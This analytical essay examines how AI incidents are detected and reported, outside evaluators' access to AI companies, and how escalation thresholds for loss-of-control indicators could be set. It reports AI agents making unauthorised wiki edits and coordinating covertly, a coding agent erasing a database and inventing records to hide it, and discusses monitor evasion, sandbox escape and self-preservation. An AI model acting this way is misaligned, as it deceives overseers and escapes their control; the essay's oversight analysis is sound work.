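Other cases suggest that slow detection was common. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that a search of its own sites had found unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the agents' traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May, more than four months before the announcement. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more sites where agents had gathered.

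On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the earliest happened the previous October. OpenAI writes in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* that it observed all six in the six months before the announcement. If both are right, the October incident went unobserved for at least four and a half months. OpenAI blames both weak security controls and models that improved faster than it expected. The weak controls are the more encouraging explanation, because a company can fix them without slowing its research.

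### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires only that companies report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a deadline in days.

| Rule | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
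|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour limit an authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | New York State |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and national authorities |

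Whether or not any of these rules covered the Medicare breach, its dates can be compared with their time limits. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August. OpenAI sent its email two weeks after 27 August.

All these periods begin only once the developer knows of the incident or has determined that one occurred. In the Medicare case, up to 54 of the 83 days would have passed before any of them began. Reporting rules can shorten the time to disclosure, but they do little to speed up detection unless they also require companies to look for incidents.

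The definitions leave further gaps. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that US transparency laws would not have covered the Hugging Face and wiki incidents. No federal law required OpenAI to disclose them either.

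European rules reach further, but their limits are also unclear. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the Code's categories cleanly. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met a deadline. The Commission also said OpenAI had filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems.

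OpenAI has since set its own deadlines, promising to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations have no fixed deadline, and Fried and Sabin report that these will generally be complex cases involving third parties. People outside the company most need an early warning in those cases. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and a firm deadline for that notice would largely make up for the lack of a deadline on the full report.

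OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how staff detect, assess, contain and report incidents, but sets no time limit for detecting or containing them. It lists notification from regulators or the press as one way the company might learn of an incident.

### How fast institutions respond

Companies can change their own rules quickly. OpenAI published its disclosure framework 12 days after the wiki became public. Regulators took longer to ask formal questions. The EU AI Office gained enforcement powers in August and later sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a commissioner's announcement of the requests appeared in the press on 14 October, about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. Legal experts still disagree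 about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents.

Legislation takes longer still. Australia set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. If that law took effect in June 2027, a year after the breach, and the task horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, agents could by then complete tasks about ten times as long as those they could complete at the time of the breach.

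After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer. Congress could use its investigative powers to force a reply, but that would take time. A standing duty to report would make the request unnecessary.

Somani and colleagues had identified many of these weaknesses in July 2025. They found that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and that detection depended on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little independent validation. They recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting and set up disclosure channels, and that developers train regularly for emergencies. More than a year later, OpenAI's warning to Australia went to a general inbox that staff read once a day.

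### What drills could measure

No AI developer appears to publish any of these intervals regularly. The public figures come from reporters, outside researchers and documents that officials released after an incident. Incident databases are a poor substitute. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* entry gives a single incident date and doesn't separately date detection and disclosure. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the wiki activity in spring 2024, two years too early, so calculating the time to disclosure from it would give more than two years instead of 103 days.

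Developers could improve the record by publishing six dates for each incident: when the act began and ended, when somebody noticed, when the company decided what to do, when it told those affected and when it told the public. Even then, the average time to detect could make a company look slower because it had searched more carefully. Suppose ten incidents occur, and staff notice six within an hour while the other four stay hidden. The average is at most an hour. If the company later searches its logs and finds the other four 60 days after they happened, the average rises to about 24 days.

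Drills avoid this problem because the organisers know how many acts there were to find. A company could have an agent do something forbidden but harmless, such as writing a marked file to a website the company owns, without telling the staff on duty. The organisers would record when the alarm sounds, when a person with authority responds and when the agent takes its last action. The time of the last action should come from the agent's logs, since an order to stop may not take effect at once. If staff caught 46 of 50 planted acts within an hour and missed the other 4 entirely, the company could report that it caught 92% within an hour, rather than an average time for the 46, which would leave out the misses.

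The drills should also take place at night and at weekends, when fewer people are at work. Some should involve many agents at once, because stopping thousands of runs that share passwords and messages is much harder than stopping one.

A separate drill could test how a warning gets from the company to the government. The developer would send a warning marked as practice, and both sides would record when somebody read it, when it reached an official who could act on it, and when that official replied. In the Medicare case those steps took days, and a single practice email would probably have revealed that the inbox was checked once a day before a real warning arrived.

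Drills can only test for acts that the organisers have thought of. A company that had never imagined its agents communicating on an abandoned wiki would not have tested for it. Good results would show that staff respond quickly once an alarm sounds, but the company would still need to search old logs for acts that no alarm was built to detect.

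## Who can check the readings?

A company that ran such drills would hold the only full record of the results. Most other indicators have the same weakness, because the strongest models and the most informative data are inside the companies. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Outsiders can calculate a trend from released models, but it lags while companies keep their newest models to themselves, and it can mislead.

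Adding the latest unreleased models to Anthropic's index scores raised the estimated speedup only from about 1.7 to 1.9, but it changed the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz points out that the released models' scores alone could be read as a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, and that the unreleased models' scores rule this out. A government that relied on public scores might therefore have planned for a slowdown that the company's own data contradicted.

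### Four levels of access

| Arrangement | What outsiders see | Who chooses the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Released models | The outsiders |
| Company reports | Results the company publishes | The company |
| Outside review of a company report | The report, sometimes a private version of it, and answers to questions | Mostly the company |
| Evaluators inside the company | Internal data, systems and staff | The evaluators, within limits the company sets |

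Anybody can repeat a test on a public model, but outsiders cannot repeat a company's internal work, so a company's report on that work can be impossible to check even when nothing has been redacted (removed before publication). Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but METR noted that the report relied substantially on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of their results.

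Outside reviewers can ask for missing evidence. When Anthropic wrote a report in 2025 on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, METR (2025) obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and METR's review went through several revisions. Reviewers can also disagree publicly, as METR did when it found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. A company's private account can also differ from its public one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast, but privately called it plausible that the speedup was more than twofold.

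Evaluators who work inside a company can look for evidence that nobody has offered them. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises, published in March and October 2026, in which outsiders attacked the systems that monitor internal agents at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says that six METR staff received company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

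Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR meets that standard better than most consultants would, since it is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still needs a company's permission to return, which gives it a reason to avoid conflict with that company. Few other groups could take METR's place, and *The situation we are in* quotes a warning that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development.

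### What METR proposed in October

In October 2026, METR published a proposal for keeping people outside AI companies better informed about the risk of losing control of the most advanced AI. It had piloted this kind of risk assessment earlier in the year. For the pilot's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought.

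In METR's assessment of Anthropic, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that no company in the pilot had removed anything important to METR's conclusions, apart from what the report noted.

The right to disclose redactions covers evidence that METR saw but could not print, not evidence that a company never showed it. METR has said in the past that it does not claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight. Its assessments inform people about a risk but do not certify that a company is safe.

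### What a reader can infer from a redacted report

METR's November assessment is the hardest test of these terms so far. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

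The index scores and the range of alternative estimates are public, so outsiders can still redo that part of the analysis, and some have. They also know which conclusions rest on hidden evidence, and for those they have to decide how far to trust METR.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's progress has doubled, and an evaluator then reports a doubling with the evidence redacted. If the evaluator would report a doubling in 80% of cases where it had happened and 20% of cases where it hadn't, the reader should now put the chance at 80%. If those rates were 60% and 40%, the chance would be only 60%. Because the reader can't judge the evidence directly, the result depends on the evaluator's reliability, and the reader can learn little about that from the redacted report.

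METR's record gives some reason to trust its readings. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and a finding that contradicts the evaluators' expectations is less likely to come from wishful thinking. METR had also publicly criticised an Anthropic report six months earlier.

It is harder to guess what the missing evidence would show. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration. METR itself is more guarded, writing that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to put it together. Anthropic's decision to remove something also doesn't show whether it supported the case for acceleration, because a competitor could learn as much from the details of a training method that failed as from one that worked.

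A company could often withhold less. It could publish the factor by which its experiment compute had grown without giving the amount, or release figures a year later, when they would be less useful to competitors. Delayed figures would come too late for an early warning, but outsiders could use them to check whether the evaluators had judged well. Evaluators could also assess whether the redactions are justified. METR did this for the 2025 sabotage report and found that, on balance, they were.

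### Evidence before audits

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that an auditor of AI companies needs a standard to audit against, and that nobody yet knows enough about loss of control to write one. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies' safety claims are too general to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

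She therefore wants outside investigators to work like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they would not have to trust their judgement on every difficult question. Competitors could learn enough about one another's safety methods to try them, an exchange that is socially and legally difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry, who would gain less from faster progress, could join the debate about standards. Everybody could see which evaluators did careful work, so a company would find it harder to hire a lenient one.

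Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. For example, METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack without its prompts or code, but she believes a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she can. METR's Anthropic assessment, which came six weeks after her essay, fell well short of that standard.

Cotra's argument is strongest for broad questions, such as whether a company's overall risk is acceptable. Some narrower promises are easier to check before the science is settled. If a company promised to limit its largest training run to a certain amount of compute, an auditor could check its records against that limit without any theory of loss of control. Cotra also considers verification valuable, but thinks producing evidence is more urgent.

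There are also good reasons for confidentiality. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, including data on compute and training. It also worries about accelerating other developers, which is partly a safety concern because a published shortcut could speed up the process the indicators are meant to track. But confidentiality also protects a commercial advantage, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

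Sharing secrets with evaluators also gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May, but failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near misses. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a code name.

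These arguments are stronger for some indicators than for others. Publishing details of a faster training method could help a competitor build stronger models, while publishing the share of planted violations that a monitor caught would mostly help a competitor build a better monitor. Publishing the monitor's specific blind spots would be riskier, since future models might learn from them. Companies have the most to lose from being open about acceleration, so outside access matters most for that indicator.

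### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, who may risk their jobs by talking. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 position paper on monitoring chains of thought.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety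 oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The public record does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke. The researchers could have had good reasons for contacting METR and still have broken a legitimate rule. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators.

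The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whoever is right in the dispute, cautious employees will say less if they are unsure what they may tell an evaluator, and the evaluator may mistake their silence for a lack of problems. Before an assessment starts, the company and the evaluator could agree in writing on which staff may speak, what they may share and who decides in doubtful cases. Employees could then point to the agreement if a manager objected.

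### Making access compulsory

So far, evaluators have entered these companies by invitation. Anthropic says that it and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. However, a company can interpret such a pledge narrowly or abandon it. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* recommends that the US Congress require regular assessments modelled on METR's pilot. Evaluators would see internal models and proprietary information, and companies would have no right to approve the final report.

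Congress can also demand documents without passing a new law. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the evidence missing from METR's report. A subpoena is better suited to a particular dispute than to continuous monitoring, because it yields one set of records, while an indicator needs the same measurement repeated over time. Legislators would need technical staff to interpret the material and would have to protect any trade secrets in it.

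Whistleblower protection would help outsiders get evidence they don't know to ask for. Safety researchers have called for much stronger protection, partly so that the public can learn whether companies follow their own policies. The OpenAI case suggests that such a law should settle whether it covers disclosures to independent evaluators. If it protected only reports to a government agency, an employee could still lose their job for giving an evaluator the same information. But protecting every disclosure to an evaluator would prevent companies from punishing careless handling of real secrets. A reasonable compromise would be to protect disclosures to approved evaluators who are bound by confidentiality.

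Governments could also check compute, which is harder to hide than a research result. In its March 2025 advice to the US government, METR suggested preparing to require reports of training runs above a certain scale, and measuring how far leading developers had automated their research. Reports of large runs would miss much of that research. If developers had to report only runs above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a company could carry out 1,000 experiments of 10²⁴ operations each, ten times the threshold in total, and report nothing. A more useful rule would require developers to report all their research compute, divided into experiments, training and running AI agents. Inspectors could compare the total with the company's purchases of chips and cloud services, but they would need internal records to check the breakdown.

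The most radical proposal, *Plan A*, would end secrecy in AI research. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and describes an agreement in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that everyone could see roughly whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code, and run any experiment that a researcher could run. Participants who disliked what they saw could try to negotiate a ban. The agreement would weaken Anthropic's main argument for redaction, because a competitor that learned of a faster method could not freely use it to race ahead. But it would work only if both governments could enforce the limits they agreed on, because otherwise the shared research would help whoever broke them.

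## How could an escalation threshold be set?

Even when everyone trusts an indicator's reading, they still have to decide what level should trigger action. The most direct way to set this escalation threshold is to estimate the level at which the danger begins and how long the response takes, then set the threshold early enough for the response to finish before the danger begins.

### Working backwards from the response

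Take the task horizon as the indicator. Let *D* be the horizon at which the danger begins, *d* the doubling time in months, *R* the months that the response takes and *T* the months between tests. In the worst case a model passes the threshold just after a test, so nobody notices for *T* months, and the response then takes another *R*. Over that time the horizon grows by a factor of 2^((*R* + *T*)/*d*), so the alarm must sound at

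alarm level = *D* / 2^((*R* + *T*)/*d*)

Suppose the danger begins at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of skilled work. This is an assumption, since nobody knows at what horizon people would start to lose control. METR's November 2026 figure for the doubling time is 3.6 months. If tests are 3 months apart and the response takes 12 months, up to 15 months could pass between crossing the alarm threshold and having the response ready. The horizon would double about 4.2 times in 15 months, growing 18-fold, so the alarm should be set near 9 hours.

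METR's published time-horizon estimates passed 9 hours in February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6. By November the horizon was about 40 hours, or one work week. At the same pace, it would double twice more and reach 160 hours in about seven months. A 12-month response begun in November would finish nearly five months after that.

The next table keeps the danger level at 160 hours and the tests 3 months apart.

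| Time the response takes | Alarm level if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 88 hours | 50 hours | 16 hours |
| 6 months | 66 hours | 28 hours | 5 hours |
| 12 months | 36 hours | 9 hours | 30 minutes |
| 24 months | 11 hours | 53 minutes | 18 seconds |

With a two-year response and the present doubling time, the alarm should have sounded at 53 minutes, a level the leading models reached in early 2025. When the formula gives a level that models have already passed, the response is too slow and people have to shorten it, which they can do by completing the slow parts beforehand. If 9 months of a 12-month response go into drafting rules, training staff and securing servers, that work could start at 9 hours, and the 3 months of final measures could start at 50 hours.

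### When growth speeds up

Halving the doubling time doubles the exponent in the formula, which squares the required safety margin. In the example, the margin rises from 18-fold to about 320-fold, so the alarm should move from 9 hours to 30 minutes. If it stays at 9 hours, the horizon will reach 160 hours seven and a half months after crossing it. A test may come 3 months after the crossing, leaving four and a half months for a response that needs 12. A threshold based on the old trend therefore gives too little warning of a sudden speedup, which is one of the dangers it is meant to catch.

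In March 2025, a planner who trusted METR's original 7-month doubling time would have set this alarm at 36 hours. At the present rate, the horizon would grow from 36 to 160 hours in less than eight months.

A safer rule is to set the threshold in months instead of hours. At each test, evaluators would estimate the growth rate again and calculate

time left = *d* × log₂(*D* / current horizon)

The alarm sounds when the time left falls below *R* + *T*. Evaluators can also use the fastest plausible growth rate instead of the average.

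METR made a similar calculation in November 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model with an estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It resampled its data to get a range of plausible starting points and growth rates for OpenAI's models, and allowed for OpenAI possibly having an equally capable internal model 60 days earlier. The worst case, taken from the 97.5th percentile of the results, was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for the two dangers it was assessing, which were a more than tenfold speedup of AI researchers and agents that could survive on their own while evading shutdown. It concluded that the risk over the next six months was very low.

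METR's worst-case upper bound was probably closer to what the leading developer achieved than METR expected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. However, METR had calculated the bound only for OpenAI, and had warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute could break the trend.

### Measurement error and the cost of mistakes

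METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. With an interval this wide, it matters whether the alarm is based on the central estimate or the upper limit. An alarm set at 9 hours would have gone off in February 2026 based on central estimates. Based on upper limits, it would have gone off in December 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimate of 5.3 hours and an upper limit of 12 hours.

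Acting on the upper limit gives more time to respond but causes more false alarms, because the limit also rises when the test is poor. If a model solves nearly every task, evaluators may find no upper limit, and the alarm would then stay on until somebody built harder tasks. That could be useful, because a developer who wants the alarm off would have a reason to pay for better tests. But acting on the upper limit makes sense only if the first response is modest, such as more frequent testing, since few people would halt a company's research because a test was too easy.

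The right level also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, people face 100 situations, 10 of them dangerous. The last three columns show the total harm from errors, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Alarm level | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 3 | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 50 |
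|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 9 | 1 | 60 | 63 | 70 | 110 |
| 9 hours | 8 | 2 | 25 | 31 | 45 | 125 |
| 20 hours | 5 | 5 | 8 | 23 | 58 | 258 |

Each level is the best choice in one of the three cases, although the indicator performs identically in all of them. Two people who agree on every measurement can therefore still want different thresholds. In general, if *p* is the probability of danger, acting is worthwhile when

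*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a real danger is 50 times as bad as raising a false alarm, people should act when the probability of danger reaches about 2%. This assumes that acting prevents the harm and that the only downside of a false alarm is the wasted response. In practice, repeated false alarms also lead people to ignore later warnings.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends a larger margin of safety the more consequential and irreversible the harm. Some regulators build this into their limits. The Dutch limit on the probability of a nuclear accident falls a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, so it treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as much worse than 100 accidents that kill 10 each.

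### Combining several indicators

No single indicator covers all three dangers, so people need a rule for combining indicators. They could act when any indicator passes its threshold, when all of them do, or when a combined score is high enough. A simple score is the number of indicators that have passed their thresholds.

Suppose each of three indicators raises an alarm in 80% of dangerous periods and 10% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. The last column shows what happens if a shared flaw keeps all three from raising an alarm in 30% of dangerous periods.

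| Rule | Dangerous periods caught | Safe periods with a false alarm | Dangerous periods caught with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 27% | 69% |
| At least two | 90% | 3% | 63% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% | 36% |

Requiring two out of three indicators looks like a good compromise only if they don't share a flaw. If they do, no rule can catch more than 70% of the dangerous periods. For example, evaluation awareness could lower the measured rates of both sandbox escape and monitor evasion. A shared flaw can also cause false alarms. If a faulty scoring program set off all three indicators in 5% of safe periods, the false alarm rate under the strictest rule would rise from 0.1% to about 5%.

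It is better to combine sources that fail for different reasons, such as staged tests, searches of company logs, reports from outsiders and records of chip purchases. Adding another test of the same kind would not help much.

A weighted score can detect when several indicators are each just below their thresholds, which the "any" rule would miss. But it lets a good reading on one indicator offset a bad reading on another. If monitor evasion tripled while the task horizon stayed the same, the score might barely change. A company could avoid this by using a score for general trends and keeping a separate limit for each indicator that is serious enough by itself to justify escalation.

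### Thresholds of risk and of capability

The assumed danger level of 160 hours is a capability threshold, because it describes what a model can do. Older industries more often set risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

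A risk threshold addresses what people care about, and it can use the same units for a cyberattack as for loss of control, but the risk is hard to estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents make 1,000 serious attempts a year to leave their environments, that 1% of these attempts evade the monitors, that 1 in 1,000 of those that do establishes an agent elsewhere, and that 1% of such cases end in catastrophe. The risk is then 1 in 10,000 a year. If each of the four numbers could be three times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 810,000 a year.

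Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk and capability thresholds. A regulator, or the company if no regulator does so, first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then map how a model could cause harm and estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the everyday trigger, because tests can measure capability more reliably than analysts can estimate risk. The risk estimate should inform the trigger but not dictate it. Training compute is even easier to measure, but it is such a rough guide to risk that Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer study.

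The calculation also shows that a capability threshold depends on the safeguards around the model. If better monitors halved the share of attempts that go unnoticed, agents could make twice as many attempts without raising the risk. With weaker monitors, the threshold should be lower even if the models have not changed. In practice, companies mostly ignore this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they use capability as a proxy for risk, which shows whether harm is possible but often not how likely it is.

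The same paper describes a "boiling frog" effect when developers measure only the risk that a model adds to an existing level. If a rule allowed each release to be 5% riskier than the last, the risk could double after about 15 releases without any of them breaking the rule. A limit on the total risk prevents this.

A red line marks an outcome as unacceptable whatever the trade-offs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. A response that begins only when a red line is reached comes too late, so an earlier warning is also needed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2025 report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, therefore pairs "red lines" for intolerable risk with "yellow lines" for early warning.

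### Thresholds for automated AI research

One of the most specific proposals, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. It sets one threshold for automation and another for acceleration, each with safeguards that developers should have ready by the time it is reached.

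A developer reaches the automation threshold when going without AI agents would reduce the productivity of its software research more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, it should thoroughly understand how it trains its models, tests them and assures their safety, even where agents do the work. It should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

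AI systems reach the acceleration threshold when they can improve to catastrophic capabilities under these conditions:

- **Speed.** The improvement is rapid, for example within a year.
- **Harm.** The resulting systems could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
- **Compute.** The process takes less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training.
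- **People.** It needs no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

By that point, developers should be promptly telling their governments about potentially catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They should also be able to stop skilled, well-funded attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software. According to the paper, AI may never reach this threshold, because cheap and rapid improvement through software alone may be impossible.

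The automation threshold is unusually easy to turn into a question for staff. OpenAI asked staff a similar question in its headcount survey, and the median answer was 40%, not far below one half.

As other evidence of automation, Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking how much code AI agents write on their own, whether they can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful staff find the agents. For acceleration, they add the pace of algorithmic progress, the uplift measured in controlled trials, and the rate of improvement on tests of dangerous capabilities. They give no value at which any of these should cause alarm. They deliberately propose no metric for the acceleration threshold, because predicting whether rapid improvement will continue beyond a year requires many kinds of evidence that are hard to specify in advance.

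Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They thought work should start immediately because most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare. The lead-time formula supports this. They projected that agents might complete week-long tasks by early 2027, but METR reported that level in November 2026, which leaves even less time than they had planned for.

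### Warning levels borrowed from intelligence work

The Institute for Security and Technology takes its scheme from Indications and Warning, a method that US intelligence developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and military build-ups. Analysts listed what an enemy would have to do before an attack, watched for those preparations and planned responses to them. For AI, the Institute lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for. It developed the list through four closed-door meetings with AI companies and researchers in 2025, along with interviews and crisis exercises.

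| Indicator | Meaning | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned | Missing or inconsistent chain of thought |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with the target's susceptibility |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | Different outputs in tests and in real use |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Concealed errors, resistance to deactivation |
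| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking access or resources beyond set limits | Unexpected network connections or permission requests |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that only looked right in training | Success by harmful or unintended means |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment during use | Unlogged changes to the model |

Documented cases of these behaviours determine the warning level:

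| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No observed cases |
| 1, low | Cases only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same behaviour |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
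| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the scheme's creators, explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Policymakers can understand that question without technical training, which is a strength of the scheme. The scheme also includes evidence from real use, whereas most capability thresholds rely on tests alone.

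But the levels are hard to apply consistently. The scheme joins many criteria with "and/or", so it is unclear whether meeting one is enough. The coding agent that erased a company's database in 2025 also invented records to hide the loss, which the Institute treats as deception with a rudimentary form of self-preservation. If concealment or measurable harm is enough, that contained incident belongs at Level 4, but if all the criteria must apply, a much more serious event could fall below Level 4. The Institute takes no position on the current level.

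The behaviours also overlap. Scheming normally involves deception, so a single act can count as two indicators and reach Level 3 without independent confirmation. Words such as "isolated" and "widespread" are not defined as rates, so the warning level could rise merely because companies used more agents.

A threshold set at Level 4 would be too late for any response that takes months. The Institute warns that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by then, and that the time between detection and intervention may be too short to contain them. Slow measures would have to begin at Level 2 or 3, when the evidence is weaker and more people will dismiss the warning as a false alarm.

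### Forecasting loss of control with a model

A forecast of where current trends lead would be a better basis for a threshold than a list of bad signs. EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, built a mathematical model to find out whether such a forecast is possible. The model divides the work AI does to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work makes later systems harder to oversee and more likely to pass on the same tendency.

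The uncooperative share grows in two ways. Uncooperative systems reproduce their own tendencies, and cooperative developers produce some uncooperative systems by accident, which the model calls leakage. Monitors and repairs reduce the share. Leaving out human labour, evasion and work that the repairs destroy, the process is roughly

next share = (1 − *c*) × (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*))

Here *q* is the present uncooperative share, *k* the leakage rate and *c* the share of misbehaviour that developers catch and fix. EleutherAI puts *q* at 5% to start with, *k* at 6.2% and *c* at about 28%. With these values, the simplified formula gives an uncooperative share of 7.8% after one round, which eventually levels off at about 14%. If developers fixed half of all misbehaviour, it would level off at about 6%.

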